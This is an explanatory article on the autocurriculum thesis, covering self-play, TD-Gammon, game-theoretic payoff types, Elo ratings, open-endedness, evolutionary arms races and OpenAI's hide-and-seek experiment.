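# The autocurriculum thesis: does competition between AI agents drive open-ended growth in their abilities?

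## How agents learn by playing against each other

The autocurriculum thesis is the claim that competition between learning computer programs produces ever harder tasks, and so drives open-ended growth in what those programs can do. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues introduced the word "autocurriculum" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019) for a sequence of challenges that interacting learners generate for one another. The thesis grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, and in particular out of self-play, in which the program's opponent is a copy of itself. Self-play has produced programs that outplay the best humans at Go and chess. The thesis is the much stronger claim that growth in ability need not stop and that nobody has to design the tasks.

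### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a learning program, called an agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and the agent learns by adjusting the network's weights to increase the total reward. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a full game.

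Suppose an agent stands at the left end of a corridor, with a door some squares to the right. On each turn it steps left or right, and it has exactly enough turns to reach the door. It receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the door and 0 otherwise. Its policy is a single number, the probability of stepping right, which starts at one half. With the door three squares away, all three steps must go right, so at first the agent succeeds in one episode out of eight on average. After a success, the learning rule makes the steps that led there more probable, and over many episodes the probability of stepping right rises to, say, 0.9.

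The random steps at the start matter because an agent that always stepped left would never reach the door, and so would never receive a reward to learn from. Trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know is called exploration, and all reinforcement learning depends on it.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

If the door is twenty squares away, a beginner that steps right half the time succeeds about once in a million episodes, and until its first success it has no way to tell good steps from bad ones. An agent that has practised in the short corridor and steps right nine times in ten reaches the far door in about 12% of its episodes, often enough to learn from. A curriculum is a sequence of tasks that directs learning in this way.

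Under many current training methods, an agent learns nothing from a task when all its attempts fail or all succeed. These methods let the agent attempt the same task several times and adjust the policy according to each attempt's reward minus the average. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all four fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average and every difference is 0. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing methods for training language models on reasoning questions provably fail to learn from questions the model always fails or always solves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from such training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task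 at all.

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and its reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds and largest at *p* = ½. *GenEnv* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of training, that the expected squared size of the learning update is proportional to this variance. Measurements in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) roughly agree. On problems that a model had solved one to six times in eight, the success rate was 0.16 to 0.18 higher when the model next tried them, compared with 0.05 and 0.02 at the two ends of the scale. By the formula, the model should learn more than twice as much from a problem solved four times in eight as from one solved once in eight, but the measured gains were similar across this range, so a broad range of difficulty seems to be suitable for training.

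A task's difficulty also depends on the agent attempting it. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tracked 1,495 arithmetic word problems while a language model trained on them, and found that individual problems shifted between easy and hard, sometimes back again. A list sorted by difficulty before training therefore becomes inaccurate as the model learns. They also tested whether it is best to stay with medium problems. Doing so gave 64.5% accuracy on the test set, while moving on to somewhat harder problems gave 65.9% and moving on to even harder ones gave 64.1%. These are averages over three runs with a spread of up to 0.8 percentage points, so the ordering is only suggestive.

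Agents need a steady supply of tasks at the right level of difficulty. Foster and colleagues note how much human effort this takes for language models. Researchers have tried to automate it since at least 2017, when *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* described a second network that learns to propose goals the agent reaches neither too rarely nor too often. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) still relies on the same principle. In self-play, the opponent supplies the tasks.

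### Self-play and TD-Gammon

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in the early 1990s, made people take the method seriously. In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions along a track. A player can hit a lone enemy checker and send it back to the start, or build a blockade in its path.

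*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that takes in a board position and estimates how the game will end. The network plays both sides, scoring every position the dice allow and picking the best one for the side whose turn it is. After each move, training shifts the estimate for the earlier position a little towards the estimate for the later one, and at the end of the game it shifts the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, the results come to influence the estimates for the earlier positions that led to them. This helps the learner work out which moves deserve the credit when the reward arrives only at the end, a problem common to all games.

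The network's weights started out random, so it played badly at first. Its early games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 for human players. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting the opponent and not leaving its own checkers exposed. After some tens of thousands it had learned concepts that depend on context, for example that a certain blocking point is valuable early on but a liability once the other checkers are home. After 200,000 games, a network with no built-in knowledge of backgammon strategy played at a strong intermediate level, about equal to Neurogammon, Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded games between experts.

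Instead of a teacher, the network had an opponent that improved whenever it did. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of related methods, describes the advantage of self-play as always giving the policy an opponent of comparable skill. Leibo and colleagues call such an opponent "neither too strong nor too weak". In a symmetric game without draws, an agent wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, whatever its skill level. Its chance of success, *p*, therefore stays at one half, where *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, without anyone having to set the difficulty.

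TD-Gammon reached master level only after Tesauro gave the network a set of hand-designed features, the same ones Neurogammon had used, so it is a less pure example of learning through self-play than its reputation suggests. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.0, with much more training and a short look-ahead search, lost 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Tournament players abandoned a 30-year-old habit and copied some of its opening moves.

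Backgammon also suits self-play unusually well. Tesauro attributes this partly to the dice, which push the game into varied positions whatever the players intend. The dice also help bring even random games to an end, which matters because the program gets no reward until a game ends. He warns that in a game without chance, a program that plays only against itself may see a narrow range of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

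### Three kinds of game

Whether a rival keeps giving a learner something new to learn depends on the rewards. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Backgammon, chess and Go are zero-sum, and so is matching pennies, in which two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Row wins a point from Column if the coins match and loses one to Column if they differ.

| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | Column: heads | Column: tails |
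|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to confess or lie without knowing what the other will do. The version here uses the prison terms from Zhang and colleagues as negative rewards.

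| Prisoner's Dilemma (mixed-motive) | Column: confess | Column: lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: confess** | −7, −7 | −1, −8 |
| **Row: lie** | −8, −1 | −2, −2 |

Row and Column each spend one year less in prison by confessing, whatever the other does. So both confess and serve seven years each, though they would have served only two each if both had lied. This is an example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates.

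In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, and the only difficulty is coordination. For example, two people who meet in a narrow passage can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Otherwise, they bump into each other.

| Passing in a corridor (common-payoff) | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

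A player's best response is the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Suppose the players in each table take turns switching to their best response. In the passage they settle at once, since the best response to "left" is "left" and neither player then gains by changing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settle on confessing. In matching pennies Row wants to match and Column wants to differ, so every switch by one gives the other a reason to switch, and they settle only if both choose at random with even odds. Matching pennies is the only zero-sum game of the three, and the only one in which the problem each player faces keeps changing. This is one reason to think competition is special, although in such a small game the new problem is always one of the same two.

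### What a rating measures

Researchers usually report progress in self-play as an Elo rating, a measure that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If the players have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, then A's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

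A player's expected score is 50% against an equally rated opponent, 64% with a 100-point lead, and 76% with a 200-point lead. After each game, both players' ratings change in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores, so beating a higher-rated opponent raises a player's rating more than beating a lower-rated one.

The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so a rating places a player relative to others in the same pool and has no fixed zero. Suppose a laboratory saves a copy of its agent every week, and each copy scores 64% against the one before. The rating rises by 100 points a week, or 1,000 in ten weeks, but all the games behind that rise were between copies of the same agent. If each week's progress consisted of learning to exploit a habit of the previous week's copy, the agent would play no better against an opponent without that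 habit.

For this reason Tesauro relied on outside checks. He lists matches against a benchmark program, which give accurate statistics that are hard to translate into human terms. He also lists games against human masters, which are slow, so a few dozen is usually the limit. Finally, he describes rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end several thousand times with different dice to see which move does best.

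A rating from within one game, however accurate, measures only skill at that game. It can't show transfer, which is whether practice in the game makes an agent better at a different task. TD-Gammon's training did not even cover all of backgammon. It left out the doubling cube, which a player uses to offer to double the stakes. Tesauro handled those decisions afterwards by feeding the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

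### Open-endedness

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact definition of "open-ended", a term people often use vaguely. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, scientific papers, or the successive policies of an agent in training. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes next. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

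Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number *T* after seeing the first *t* artifacts. Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any *t*, then for every *T* > *t* there is a later artifact *T*′ with a larger expected error. Learnability means that the expected error for any given artifact *T* falls as *t* grows.

Each condition excludes systems that the other would allow. A television showing random static is learnable, but once the observer understands that it is static, it shows nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it is open-ended for only a limited time, such as a month.

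Being superhuman at a fixed game does not meet this definition, which concerns a sequence rather than a level of skill. A finished program that beats every human in the same way each time produces nothing new. Whether the process of training such a program is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for human experts because its successive policies kept surprising them and they could learn from its play. An average player would at some point stop learning from so strange a style. An oracle who already knew the optimal strategy for Go, and looked only at how each new policy scored against it, would never see anything novel.

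The thesis is about growth without limit, so it should be judged from the oracle's view. The space of strategies in Go is finite, even though it is so large that human experts cannot see its end. Hughes and colleagues themselves call AlphaGo's superhuman intelligence narrow, and say that this kind of self-play cannot by itself lead to new science or technology that requires combining insights from different fields.

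## The argument that competition creates its own curriculum

Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind take intelligence to be the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. On that view, an agent becomes only as clever as its environments require. In 2019 people mostly built those environments by hand, such as mazes to navigate, terrain to forage over, and tests of memory and visual search from psychology laboratories. The work is much like designing video games, and once an agent has mastered one environment, somebody has to make another. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck the "problem problem".

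They illustrate it with a version of Go for one player, who places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to fill the edge with 72 stones, which surround the 289 points inside. A player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the white stones block this easy solution, and the game becomes deep enough to have occupied people for thousands of years.

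The example shows that an opponent can turn a trivial task into a deep one, but not that an opponent is necessary for depth. A mathematician can work alone for a lifetime without running out of problems. Some two-player games, such as noughts and crosses, also soon stop being interesting because careful play always ends in a draw.

Leibo and colleagues also appeal to nature, where nobody designs the environments. Each species is part of the environment to which the others must adapt, so an innovation in one creates a new problem for the rest. In their example, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later species came to depend on it. Because this example involves no contest, it supports only the broader idea that living things change each other's circumstances.

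### Exploration by exploitation

In a game with other players, an agent must learn which strategy to choose and how to carry it out through a long sequence of small actions. Leibo and colleagues call a policy that carries out a strategy an "implementation policy". They define a "challenge" as a change in how well one policy does compared with others. An opponent that changes strategy creates a challenge, because the agent must now learn to carry out a different response.

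Suppose a footballer practises penalties against a goalkeeper who always stays in the middle. Kicks to the left score seven times in ten and kicks to the right four times in ten. A player who does what has worked best will always kick left, and will never get better at kicking right. Then the goalkeeper learns to cover the left, and kicks there score only three times in ten. Kicking right is now the better choice, so the player switches to it and with practice scores eight times in ten, until the goalkeeper learns to cover that side too.

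The player acquired a second skill without choosing to experiment. It kept doing what looked best, and changes in its surroundings led it to new behaviour. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". In reinforcement learning, exploration is usually thought to mean giving up some expected reward, since the agent must sometimes try actions that look worse than its current best. Leibo and colleagues expect exploration by exploitation to free learners from local optima, solutions that no small change improves even though a very different solution would be better.

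The footballer could progress only because kicks to the right already scored sometimes, which gave the player successes to learn from, and because the player still had room to improve. Once the player can kick well to both sides and the goalkeeper can cover both, they may keep switching sides forever without either becoming more skilful.

### Rivals outside and conflicts within

Leibo and colleagues apply the argument to species, learning agents and whole societies, all of which they call "adaptive units". An exogenous challenge comes from outside the unit, through competition with others at the same level. Self-play in a zero-sum game is the simplest case. Leibo and colleagues also cite a theory of human evolution in which people gained status by manipulating one another. As people became cleverer, they were harder to manipulate, so evolution favoured still cleverer manipulators. This runaway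 competition ended when anatomy prevented brains from growing any larger.

Malthusian reinforcement learning is an algorithm in which successful groups of agents grow in number. Growth makes resources scarcer, so a policy that worked in a small population may fail once its success has made the population larger. Leibo and colleagues report that this pressure pushes agents out of poor solutions where the best single-agent training methods get stuck.

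An endogenous challenge arises inside a unit when its parts compete or fail to coordinate. Cells can escape the body's controls and become cancerous, and worker ants or bees can reproduce at the expense of their colony. Members of a human group can overuse a shared pasture or fishery, and the rules the group makes to prevent this create a new problem of who will enforce them.

The two kinds of challenge affect each other. Insect colonies with little internal conflict do better against rival colonies, so competition between groups can favour cooperation within them. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat competition and cooperation as equally important sources of new challenges. The autocurriculum thesis is narrower than their argument because it emphasizes competition, but its claim of open-ended growth is much bolder.

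### Circling, forgetting and memory

Leibo and colleagues claim only that groups of learners "sometimes" generate a curriculum, and that the challenges grow more complex "under certain conditions". They discuss several ways the process can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, players who keep switching to whatever beats the last choice are back where they began after three changes. The same can happen in a richer game if agents forget how to beat old strategies, which can then return. Successful self-play programs therefore usually train against a large and varied collection of past policies as well as the latest one.

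Play in a game with few strategies tends instead to approach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. Leibo and colleagues think that Go and chess are large enough to avoid this in practice. They point to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. It rediscovered some standard human sequences, then dropped some of those for new variants. The chess openings preferred by its successor, AlphaZero, also changed during training. Leibo and colleagues presume that the programs dropped these moves because they had found better ones, but a program cycling through the same strategies would also drop moves it had used before. Matches between early and late versions would be better evidence of improvement.

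Leibo and colleagues conclude that autocurricula may not solve the problem problem. The sequence may cycle back to earlier challenges, and the mechanism is not unique to humans, so it cannot by itself explain why only humans have accumulated so much technology. They suggest that the missing part is cultural memory. A growing population competes for limited resources, which creates pressure to innovate. People copy innovations that work, and this lets the population grow further. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill when one master craftsman dies. They list how to reproduce this loop in software as an open question.

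Memory keeps players from cycling through the same strategies, but it does not give them anything new to learn. Rock-paper-scissors players who remember the answer to every move end up choosing at random, as in matching pennies, and learning stops. For progress to continue, the game must also keep offering strategies that the players have not tried and that reward greater skill.

### Five claims

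The autocurriculum thesis combines five claims, and different evidence would refute each of them.

1. One agent's progress changes the other's task. This is false in any game where the same policy is best whatever the other player does, as confessing is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
2. The new task is at a difficulty from which the other agent can learn. If one side pulls so far ahead that the other loses every game and stops improving, the claim fails.
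3. The sequence neither stalls nor circles. A lasting plateau against strong outside opponents would count against this, as would a late version of an agent that loses to an early one.
4. The skills transfer outside the game. To test this, researchers can give the agent a different task and compare it with an agent that has had the same amount of some other training. If the first agent learns no faster and performs no better, competition has taught it only the game.
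5. Competition, and not just any changing task, is what drives the growth. The natural comparison is with a task-setter, a model or algorithm that produces tasks for a learner in place of an opponent. If agents gain the same abilities that way for the same cost, competition is not necessary.

An experiment can support some of these claims without testing the others. TD-Gammon trained against an opponent that changed as the network learned and stayed at a useful level of skill, but nobody tested whether this training helped with anything except backgammon. Tesauro's tests of the program against masters also didn't show whether the network would have learned as much from a well-chosen sequence of positions as it did from an opponent.

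The weak version of the thesis is that competition can produce skills that nobody planned. This requires only that the task changes and remains learnable for a while, so one good example is enough to establish it. TD-Gammon is probably such an example, since tournament players found its unfamiliar opening moves good enough to copy.

The strong version of the thesis is that competition produces general ability without limit. This requires all five claims to be true together and to remain true indefinitely. No finite experiment can prove that, because an agent that is still improving when its training ends might have stopped improving soon afterward. Failures are more informative, especially if they recur across different games and persist with longer training.

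### Arms races and the Red Queen

The strong version draws much of its appeal from evolution, which has produced new forms of life for billions of years without anyone setting the tasks. *Arms races between and within species*, a 1979 paper by the biologists Dawkins and Krebs, described how conflict might drive this. An adaptation in a predator changes which prey survive, the prey evolve a counter-adaptation, and that changes which predators do well. If each side keeps responding, the result may be a runaway escalation.

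Dawkins and Krebs described several possible outcomes of such a race. One lineage may drive the other extinct, or reach an optimum that keeps the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point where neither gains from a small change, as flowers and bees may have done, or the two may cycle without end. None of these outcomes is unlimited growth, and they did not claim that arms races explain most evolutionary change.

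Dawkins and Krebs also doubted that races between similar species matter much, because competitors tend to diverge. Two bird species that eat the same seeds may evolve to eat different ones, and so compete less. This objection has less force against self-play, because the rules of a zero-sum game keep the players in the same contest. Rivalry within a species, such as males competing for mates, is a closer parallel to an agent playing copies of itself. Dawkins and Krebs suggest that this kind of race may help to explain why lineages evolve larger bodies, and even why some die out. Traits that win such a contest may be useless or harmful outside it, so skills learned through self-play may also fail to transfer to other tasks.

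Leigh Van Valen had proposed a more ambitious theory in 1973. As Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, recounts, Van Valen studied the fossil record and found that the members of a group seemed to go extinct at a constant rate, however long they had already existed. If *N*<sub>0</sub> species exist at the start and λ is the extinction rate, then the number left after time *t* is

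*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.

If lineages go extinct at a constant rate λ, half of them are gone after a time of ln 2 / λ. At a rate of 0.1 per million years, half would disappear in about 6.9 million years, and half of the remainder in the next 6.9 million. A constant rate is odd if evolution makes species better adapted, because old lineages should then be safer than young ones. Van Valen explained this by arguing that a species' competitors, predators and parasites evolve as well. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

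Van Valen described the process as a "self-driving … perpetual motion" of the environment (quoted in Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014, *Running with the Red Queen*). It is the closest biological parallel to the first claim of the autocurriculum thesis, that each participant's progress changes the task for the others. It is awkward support for growth in ability, though, because the theory predicts endless change with no lasting gain in fitness relative to other species. Van Valen wanted to explain evidence that survival does not get easier. Solé cites research in which modern mammal species are as likely to go extinct as their ancestors were 200 million years ago. Survival among evolving rivals is only a relative measure, like a rating among copies of one agent.

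Biologists have since found that the type of conflict matters. Brockhurst and colleagues consider ordinary competition for resources "generally unlikely" to sustain perpetual change because competitors diverge, the same reason Dawkins and Krebs gave. They expect such change more often between hosts and parasites, where one side's gain comes directly from the other's loss and selection on the two is about equally strong. Selection is less balanced in many contests between predators and prey. For example, selection for speed is stronger on rabbits than on foxes, because a rabbit that loses the race dies and the fox would only have missed a meal.

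Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three patterns of coevolution:

| Pattern | How it works | Closest counterpart in games |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | Parasites adapt to the commonest host type, so rare types do better and become common in turn | Rock-paper-scissors |
| Escalatory | Each side evolves to exceed the other on one scale, such as the strength of a poison and the resistance to it | An arms race in a single skill |
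| Chase | The victim evolves away from the exploiter in any of many directions, and the exploiter follows | A search through a large space of strategies |

The same pair of organisms can shift from escalation to fluctuation. Brockhurst and colleagues describe an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria became more resistant and the virus more infectious. But resistance also harmed the bacteria, and as the harm grew, escalation gave way to fluctuation, in which new types kept replacing old ones but overall resistance and infectivity stopped rising. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance does more harm, fluctuation appeared from the beginning. A designer of simulated agents need not build in such harm, so self-play might escalate for longer, but the experiment shows that an arms race can turn into a cycle while both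 sides are still changing.

Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, reject the theory more broadly. Fossil species often stay much the same for tens of thousands or even millions of years, and living species often survive with adaptations that are only adequate. To see how common perpetual change should be, they built a simple model of three species, each with a single trait. Each species pushes the trait of each of the others up or down, which makes six influences and 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible arrangements. All three traits keep changing in one direction in only three of these arrangements. In eight more, two traits do so while the third stays constant, and in the remaining 53, every trait either stays constant or moves back and forth.

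Three out of 64 is less than 5%, but the arrangements may not be equally common in nature, so this is not an estimate of how often such change occurs there. The model also has only one trait per species, so it cannot represent a chase across many traits. It does show that adding participants can sustain change but can also stop it, because their influences may cancel out.

Another dispute is whether species compete for a fixed supply of resources. Van Valen later proposed, in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, measuring fitness by the energy available for expansion instead of the number of offspring. Vermeij and Roopnarine reply that the total is not fixed, because cooperation between species can make an ecosystem more productive and leave more for everyone. They add that major evolutionary innovations that required a lot of energy cluster in periods when the climate warmed or geological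 activity released resources. If they are right, some of what looks like the product of competition also depended on changes in the environment.

### Sims's evolved creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, simulated this sort of rivalry. His creatures had bodies made of rectangular blocks, with joints, sensors and small control networks. Artificial genes encoded both body and network, so evolution could change a creature's shape and behaviour together.

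Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. If *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> were their final distances from the cube, the first creature scored

*f*<sub>1</sub> = 1 + (*d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) / (*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>).

A creature that ended one unit away while its opponent was three units away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. The two scores always added up to 2, so any gain for one creature was an equal loss for the other. A population typically had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation and produced offspring with random changes, and some offspring combined the genes of two parents. In most runs, two separate species evolved against each other, and every creature faced the best member of the other species from the previous generation.

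Creatures evolved to crawl, roll or fall onto the cube, or to reach it with a long arm. Some then evolved tactics against an opponent, such as pushing it away, covering the cube, or knocking the cube aside and following it. In some runs, the lead switched between two species many times as one evolved a way to beat the other. This is good evidence for the weak version of the thesis, since Sims specified the contest and the building blocks but none of these tactics.

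The same experiment shows that the process can be fragile. In one run, one species found a successful strategy fairly early and the other never developed an effective reply. In others, one species kept a steady lead. Most creatures behaved much the same whatever their opponent did, and only a few could follow the cube if it moved somewhere unexpected. The runs Sims plotted covered 100 generations, too few to tell whether innovation would have continued. He had no simple measure of overall progress, and judged by eye which forms of competition gave the most interesting results.

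Sims also evolved surprising creatures without competition. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he shows some that he selected for swimming, walking, jumping or following, tasks with no rival to beat. He did not measure these creatures and the competing ones on a common scale, so we can't tell from his work whether competition was necessary. Other researchers took up his method. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe several replications, including their own, on ordinary PCs instead of the parallel supercomputer Sims had used.

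### Mergers, novelty and new opponents

Even in nature, arms races may explain less of the growth in complexity than the analogy suggests. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, see no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time, and no empirical evidence that they generally do. Yet animals and plants are more complex than single-celled organisms, and Szathmáry and Maynard Smith propose that a few major transitions account for much of the difference. Each transition changed how living things store and transmit information. In many of them, organisms that had reproduced independently became parts of a larger whole that reproduced as a unit. For instance, cells joined to form multicellular bodies, and the complex cells of plants and animals contain structures that descend from free-living bacteria.

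A defender of the thesis can answer that competition helped to produce these mergers, since groups whose members cooperate can defeat groups whose members do not, as the insect colonies illustrate. This seems right but incomplete, because the growth then comes from a change in the players themselves. In a major transition, several players become one new player that can do things none of them could do before. Agents in a game with fixed players and fixed actions, such as chess, can become better at using what they have, but they can't combine into a new kind of player unless a designer has made that possible.

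Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley raised a different objection with novelty search, a method that selects candidates whose behaviour differs from that of earlier ones, without rewarding them for beating a rival or getting closer to a goal. In a maze where the most direct-looking route led to a dead end, novelty search found the exit far more often than a method that rewarded closeness to it. So a search can keep finding useful behaviour without competitive pressure. A researcher must still decide which differences count, such as where in the maze a robot ends up, whereas competing against a rival tests whether a difference matters. When Lehman and Stanley later evolved virtual creatures, they combined the search for novelty with competition between creatures of similar build. Their work weakens the claim that competition is necessary, though competition may still help refine what novelty search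 finds.

The best reply to the claim that arms races end is that simple models exaggerate how easily they do. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) argue that game theory restricts the number of possible strategies too severely and assumes that individuals know everything about their environment. Under more realistic assumptions, they say, the equilibrium disappears, and evolution is away from any stable end point much of the time. The chase pattern that Brockhurst and colleagues describe is consistent with this, since there may always be another direction to escape in. But a parasite can keep changing the shape of a protein, and its host can keep changing the matching receptor, without either acquiring a more general ability.

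Another answer is that enemies in nature do not stay paired forever. A host may lose one parasite and then meet another that has moved from a different species. Brockhurst and colleagues expect both sides to evolve especially fast after such an encounter, because neither has adapted to the other. New encounters can thus restart a stalled arms race. When two copies of an agent play a closed game, no new opponent can arrive from outside, so researchers must either supply one or build a world rich enough for the agents to develop strategies that the other has not adapted to.

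## Hide-and-seek: tool use that nobody rewarded

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena filled with movable objects. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agents learned to build shelters, climb into them with ramps and take away each other's tools, though none of this earned them any reward directly. In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, Joel Leibo, who helped introduce the word "autocurriculum", calls the game a robust example of the idea.

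### The rules

The arena is a square in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It contains fixed walls that form rooms, along with boxes and ramps that any agent can grab and drag. Each team has one to three agents. An agent can also lock an object in place, and only its own team can then unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange objects. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents are also penalized for straying too far outside the play area.

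Each agent acts independently, with its own memory, and perceives only what is in front of it and in its line of sight. It receives positions and other measurements rather than images. The agents train by self-play with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update to the policy small. They receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so moving one increases their reward only if it changes who can see whom.

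### Six stages

Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages of play. The first five counts below are theirs, rounded, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine.

| Stage | Team that innovates | New behaviour | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Seekers chase, hiders flee | From early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders | Block doorways or build shelters with boxes | 25 million |
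| Ramp use | Seekers | Push a ramp to the fort and climb in | 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | Move the ramps away and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Ride on top of a box to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | Lock the boxes in advance | 458 million |

At first the agents move about aimlessly. Once the seekers can chase, running away is no longer enough, because the whole hiding team loses a point at every step when even one hider is visible. The hiders then benefit from anything that blocks the seekers' view. They learn to use the preparation time to drag boxes into place and lock them, shutting the seekers out before they can move.

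Once the hiders could build a good fort, the seekers lost at almost every step. Seekers had gained little by climbing while the hiders ran about in the open, but now they could use a ramp to get over the wall. They took another 75 million episodes to discover this. The hiders took only 10 million more to respond by dragging and locking the ramps, perhaps because they could already do this with boxes.

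The OpenAI team suspected that the process would end there, according to Quanta Magazine. The hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, and the boxes were too tall to climb without one. Much later, though, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and move it across the arena while standing on top, which let them look over the walls. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes before the seekers could use them.

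The sequence is good evidence for the thesis's first claim, that one agent's progress changes the other's task, because each new strategy makes some previously useless action worth learning. The skills also accumulate, rather than cycling as strategies do in rock-paper-scissors. Hiders who lock spare boxes still have to build a fort and deal with the ramps.

The strategies emerged at a very uneven pace. Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence, which had appeared only 10 million episodes after ramp use. A likely reason is that box surfing takes a long series of actions, and the seekers gain nothing until they have completed most of it. Anyone who had stopped training at 300 million episodes would have wrongly reported a plateau. The long wait also shows how weak the pressure from an opponent can be, since the seekers had a strong incentive to get past the ramp defence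 but no guidance on which actions to try.

Reward is a poor guide to the agents' progress, because one team's improvement cancels out the other's. OpenAI notes in its account of the experiment that reward can't distinguish two teams that are improving equally from two that have stopped improving. Ratings such as Elo can show that new policies beat old ones, but not whether they do so with a new skill or by refining an old one. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how often they locked them. These measures worked well here because the researchers knew which objects to watch.

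### What the progress depended on

The standard version of the experiment took 31.7 billion frames of play to reach the fourth stage, ramp defence. At 240 steps per episode, that is about 132 million episodes, a little more than you would get from the rounded figures in the table.

The batch size, which is the amount of experience the algorithm averages before it changes the policy, also mattered. The default was 64,000 short pieces of play. Halving it to 32,000 had little effect on the number of episodes needed, but with batches of 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached ramp defence. Baker and colleagues say that these runs never converged. OpenAI says only that they did not get there in the allotted number of episodes. This weaker claim is safer, given how late box surfing appeared.

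Averaging helps because a single episode is a noisy guide to what works. If the pieces of play were independent, the random error in their average would shrink with the square root of their number, so a batch of 64,000 would have half the error of a batch of 16,000. When a team loses nearly every episode, this noise can easily hide the few in which something new worked.

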